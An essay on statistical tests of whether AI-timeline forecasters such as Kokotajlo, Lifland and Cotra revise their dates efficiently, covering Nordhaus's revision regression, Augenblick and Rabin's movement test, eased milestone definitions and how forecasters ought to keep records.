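Economists have a test for forecasters who revise too slowly. In an efficient forecast, the forecaster has already used everything known at the time, including their own past revisions. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, pointed out that past revisions should then tell us nothing about later ones. Let *q*ₜ be the change in the predicted date at one revision and *q*ₜ₋₁ the change at the revision before. The test fits the line

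*q*ₜ = *β* + *λq*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ,

where *u*ₜ is whatever the line doesn't explain. An efficient forecaster has a *λ* of zero. If *λ* is 0.4 and the last revision moved the date two years later, the next one will on average add another 0.8 years on top of any constant drift, *β*. The forecaster should have included those 0.8 years the first time. A negative *λ* means that forecasters tend to overreact and then partly reverse themselves.

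A positive *λ* is very common. Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and found positively correlated revisions in 50 of them. A positive *λ* in AI forecasts would therefore suggest an ordinary reluctance to revise enough at once, rather than goalpost-shifting. However, *What Can We Learn From Revisions to the Greenbook Forecasts?* (Messina, Sinclair and Stekler, 2014) applied a related test to the US Federal Reserve's internal forecasts and found no sign of slow revision and some cases of overreaction. That test compares each revision with the forecast's eventual error, so nobody can use it on forecasts of human-level AI until human-level AI arrives.

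Average forecasts can look inefficient even when no individual revises the same way twice. Suppose a new result should bring everyone's date a year closer, but a random 40% of forecasters don't update in any given round. The average date moves 0.6 years in the first round, 0.24 in the second and about 0.1 in the third. Each revision is 40% of the one before, so *λ* is 0.4. Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues (2014), in *Information Rigidities*, found coefficients of about this size in average forecasts of economic growth, and substantially less rigidity in individual ones. The test is therefore more reliable on one person's forecasts than on survey averages or the Metaculus median.

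The greater difficulty is the small number of vintages. Dovern and colleagues had 188,639 individual forecasts. Nordhaus and Durlauf's *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* used about 1,200 revisions, and the Bank of England's *Rational expectations and fixed event forecasts* used about 23 forecasts for each of seven events. Kokotajlo's AGI median changed only five times between January 2025 and April 2026, by roughly +1, +1.5, +0.5, +0.45 and −1.5 years. The regression gives a *λ* of about 1.3 with a standard error of 1.5, which is consistent with a wide range of values. He also repeated his 2028 forecast in April 2025, and counting that as a revision of zero changes *λ* to −0.3.

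Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, suggests pooling several events when there are only a few forecasts of each. This helps less with AI, because the forecast dates for an automated coder, an automated researcher and AGI tend to move together. Pooling forecasters also helps less if they all rely on METR's data.

Revisions that overlap in time also produce false correlations. If someone measures the change over the past year every six months, each measurement shares half its period with the next, so consecutive revisions would have a correlation of about 0.5 even if the news were completely unpredictable. Dovern and colleagues avoided this by measuring three-month changes every three months.

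A last problem applies only to events with no set date. Economists forecasting growth in 2010 knew when the year would end, so their records include every revision up to the outcome. Records of AI forecasts stop before AI arrives, so the forecasts can drift even if they are unbiased, as in the uniform example, where the date moves half a year later every year. In the regression, the constant *β* should capture this steady drift. If the reader omits *β*, the estimate of *λ* is 1, and a rational forecaster appears to be ignoring the news.

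### Movement and uncertainty

Another test compares how much people change their minds with how much more certain they become. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, show that the two must be equal on average for anyone who updates correctly. Let *p* be the probability a forecaster gives to some event. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in *p*, and uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. From a first forecast *p*₀ to a last one *p*ₙ,

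average of Σ(*p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ)² = average of [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) − *p*ₙ(1 − *p*ₙ)].

For example, someone waiting to see whether two fair coins both land heads starts with a probability of 1/4. Their uncertainty starts at 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16 and ends at zero once both coins have landed.

| First coin | Second coin | Probability of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 1/4, 1/2, 1 | 5/16 |
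| Heads | Tails | 1/4, 1/2, 0 | 5/16 |
| Tails | Either (two equally likely cases) | 1/4, 0, 0 | 1/16 |

The average movement over the four equally likely results is (5 + 5 + 1 + 1)/4 sixteenths, or 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty. If someone's average movement over many events is much larger than their average initial uncertainty, they are probably overreacting to news or forgetting what they knew before. Too little movement suggests that they underreact or favour evidence for what they already believe. In a 2019 draft, Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found about 20% more movement than there should have been.

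The test needs probabilities, but most AI forecasters are known for a date. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a series of expected values can't be tested by itself, because any series, however wildly it swings, is likely for a rational person in some set of circumstances. Readers can test a forecast if the forecaster also publishes its spread, because movement in the expected date should on average match the fall in its variance. When a reader asked whether another year of data should make the AI Futures Project less uncertain, one of the forecasters replied that on average it should. He said uncertainty could still rise if AI began to look further away, because the possible dates would be spread over more years.

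Cotra published probabilities for fixed years. Her chance of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. That is a movement of 0.04 (the change squared), while her uncertainty (the probability times one minus the probability) rose from 0.13 to 0.23. These figures don't prove anything about her reasoning, because Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their main test only when total movement is at least 3, which would take 75 revisions as large as hers.

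Looking only at forecasts made before AI arrives distorts this test too. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's examples, a politician wins an election only by getting through every remaining week without a gaffe. With three weeks left and even odds of a gaffe each week, the chance of winning starts at 1/8 and rises to 1/4, 1/2 and 1 if the politician avoids one. The forecasts for a politician who wins therefore show a movement of 21/64, three times the initial uncertainty, even though they were perfect. When politicians who blundered are included, the average movement equals the initial uncertainty.

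With many small steps, the distortion goes the other way. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, then lowers it by 2.5 points a year for twenty years as AI fails to arrive. Total movement is only 0.0125, while uncertainty falls by 0.25. The forecaster looks far too stubborn only because the record contains no case in which AI arrived.

### Targets made easier

A forecaster can also make a prediction look successful by lowering the target. The same table shows this, because the date moves earlier when only the definition has changed. Based on the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, a forecaster could bring the date 25 years closer by relaxing the target from 99% of paid tasks to 90% while still calling it "human-level AI".

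An easier target can also hide a delay. In April 2025, Lifland's coding milestone was a superhuman coder, with a median of 2030. By December he was forecasting an automated coder, with a median of early 2032. In a comment on a forum copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a co-author calls this a "somewhat weaker milestone" and says they switched because it seemed more appropriate. The coding forecast slipped by about two years even though the new target was easier. His AGI forecast, which kept its definition, slipped by four years. Readers could see the difference because the forecasters published both.

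Grades of old predictions need the same check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) concluded that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. By August, the estimate had risen to 70–90%, but the forecasters had also dropped their predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing. They disclosed this, and old items do have to be dropped eventually. But without grades for the same items at both times, readers can't tell how much of the rise came from faster progress.

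An average can also hide the most important item. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the speed-up of programmers was only 17% of what *AI 2027* had predicted, while the 65% mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The AI Futures Project told readers that its starting figure for the speed-up had been too high because METR hadn't yet published its study of programmers. That is a good reason to correct the figure, but lowering it also makes later progress look better, so the fair course is to report the grade with both the original and corrected figures.

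### What to ask of forecasters

Readers can do most of these checks only if forecasters leave enough of a record. A forecaster who changes a definition should also give an updated date under the old definition. Cotra's 2022 update would then have included a date for the model she had in mind in 2020, and readers would not have to estimate that date from her inputs.

Forecasters should also make some predictions that readers can check within a year or two. Lifland and Kokotajlo's grade is useful even though they did the grading themselves, because anyone can look up the scenario and dispute the scores. For their headline figure, they cautiously chose the average over categories, which was lower than both the mean (75%) and the median (84%) over individual predictions. Todd scored company leaders in a similar way and found that things they expected within six months generally took six to eighteen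 months, which readers can use to adjust the leaders' next prediction.

Forecasters should write down their reasons when they revise a forecast. Lifland's AGI median fell from 2050 in July 2022 to 2038 in January 2024, the largest change in his record. Two years later he wrote that he forgot exactly why, and guessed that AI had improved faster than he expected. He is probably right, but nobody can now check whether the evidence he saw justified a twelve-year change.

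A sensitivity analysis shows which inputs can greatly change the forecast date. In the AI Futures model, for example, METR found that varying one parameter produced a 21-year range of dates. The more an input affects the date, the stronger a forecaster's reasons for changing it need to be.

Old versions of a forecast should stay online unaltered. When the AI Futures Project decided that its dates assume no deliberate slowdown, it edited its supplementary materials to match. A dated note beside the original wording would have clarified the forecasts just as well and still let readers see what the earlier dates were supposed to mean.
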